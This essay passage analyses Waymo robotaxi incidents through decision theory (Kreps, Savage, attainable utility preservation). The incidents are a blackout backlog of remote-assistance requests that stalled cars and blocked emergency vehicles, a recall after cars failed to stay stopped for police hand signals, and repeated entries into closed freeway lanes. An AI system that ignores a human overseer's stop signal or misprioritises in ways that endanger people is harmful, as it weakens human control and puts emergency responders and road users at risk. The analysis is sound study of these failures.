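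A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary from the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo had already planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo said the cars wait until an assistant responds, which "usually happens promptly". Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point.

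Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to existing congestion. The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 stoppages. Waymo later told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

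Waymo had allowed for dark signals and for cars that were unsure about them, but it had not adequately prepared for hundreds of cars needing the same option during one event. The same problem can arise when forty delivery robots share one operator, who needs half a minute for each question. Asking is worth 0.5 to each robot, as before, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.1, so a robot gains from asking if the answer comes in less than five minutes. A robot that asks alone waits half a minute and gains 0.45, so each robot is right to ask if it assumes that no other will. If all forty ask at once, the last waits twenty minutes, and only the first nine to be answered gain anything.

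In Kreps's theory, every option on the menu is available in every subjective state, whereas the blackout made help scarce just when it was useful. An analyst could represent the resulting backlog by giving "ask for help" a low value in a state where everybody asks, but only after somebody had thought of that state. Designers who keep an option open therefore still need a good list of contingencies, because they have to foresee what might make the option fail.

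The fallback of stopping and waiting caused trouble too. Attainable utility preservation compares every action with doing nothing, and the future-task method can use the same default. A robot outside a building can usually do nothing without much harm, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction takes options away from everyone behind it, including ambulances. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard for the condition in which an automated car may stop. He suggests that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

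Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked during smaller outages. That is plausible, because a backlog depends on how many cars need help at once and would not have occurred in a trial with a few cars. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble was apparently an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time," rejecting the idea that the blackout was a rare case.

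Smith likewise calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, so others had foreseen the possibility, though Waymo may not have. The company's published account doesn't make clear whether it overlooked a surge of this size or considered one and judged it too unlikely to plan for. Better scenario planning might have helped if Waymo overlooked the possibility, but if the company had considered it, the fault was in its estimate of the likelihood.

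The backlog may not be the whole explanation either. Before Waymo published its account, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connections. Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that the company had a poor system for prioritizing requests. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so assistants may have had to free certain cars before others could move. An assistant who treated each request separately could easily answer them in the wrong order.

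Waymo's main fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals more decisively. In Savage's terms, the company added a state to the list, which reduced how often the cars needed the option. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors in March that the company can also increase the supply of remote assistance to meet demand. More assistants would shorten the queue in another blackout, but they would not help if an earthquake cut communications. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wants them to require backup remote operations. Both think companies should need additional permits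 as their fleets grow.

### Police hand signals

A police officer directing traffic is also an overseer, and can stop a car even when the car's software has no information about the reason. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

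The officer's option to hold the car back was useful only while the car kept treating the signal as binding. A simple rule might help, such as treating a stop signal as valid until someone cancels it. The designers would then not need to list everything that might hide an officer from view, but they would still have to decide who has authority. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if a police diversion leads to a road the car may not use.

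Waymo finished updating the software for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the notice. It issued a second recall at the same time, over closed freeway lanes, but had no permanent repair for that one. According to Rivers, each recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars.

### Keeping the cars off freeways

The trouble on freeways had begun months earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing led to a recall of 3,871 cars. Rivers and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, take up the story in the autumn:

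| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries into construction lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates the software from 16 June and begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
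| 9 November | Three entries into a closed construction area | California bans Waymo from freeways from 11 November, and Waymo later stops using them nationwide |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had a second reason for the ban. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that a Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents.

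NHTSA's filing gives two possible causes for the earlier incidents: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Adding closed lanes to the cars' list would not have corrected the second fault. The June update changed both recognition and priorities, and the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

Keeping the cars off freeways is closer to Savage's remedy. Once no car can choose a freeway, a closed freeway lane cannot affect any result, so the list can leave it out. Savage made a world small by neglecting distinctions, and Waymo and the regulator did so by removing acts. Waymo had done something similar in the spring, when it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records that the interim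 remedy narrowed where and when the cars could operate.

This is the opposite of keeping options open, but it can be right. Suppose that a freeway is worth 10 to a car if the lane is open and −50 if it is closed, that city streets are always worth 6, and that the lane is closed on one trip in ten. For a car that recognises every closure in time, having both routes is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$. For a car that never recognises a closure and always takes the freeway, the same menu is worth only $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, less than the 6 it would get with city streets alone. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse therefore fails for a car that can't tell when to use the extra option. With these numbers, the car should keep the freeway option only if it recognises at least 36 percent of closures. If a closed lane were worth −500 instead of −50, it would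 have to recognise about 93 percent.

Removing the freeway denies passengers the faster route on every trip when the lanes are open. It also protects the cars only if the world that remains is small enough, and unforeseen events happen on city streets too. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after the update. The blackout also stranded the cars on city streets.
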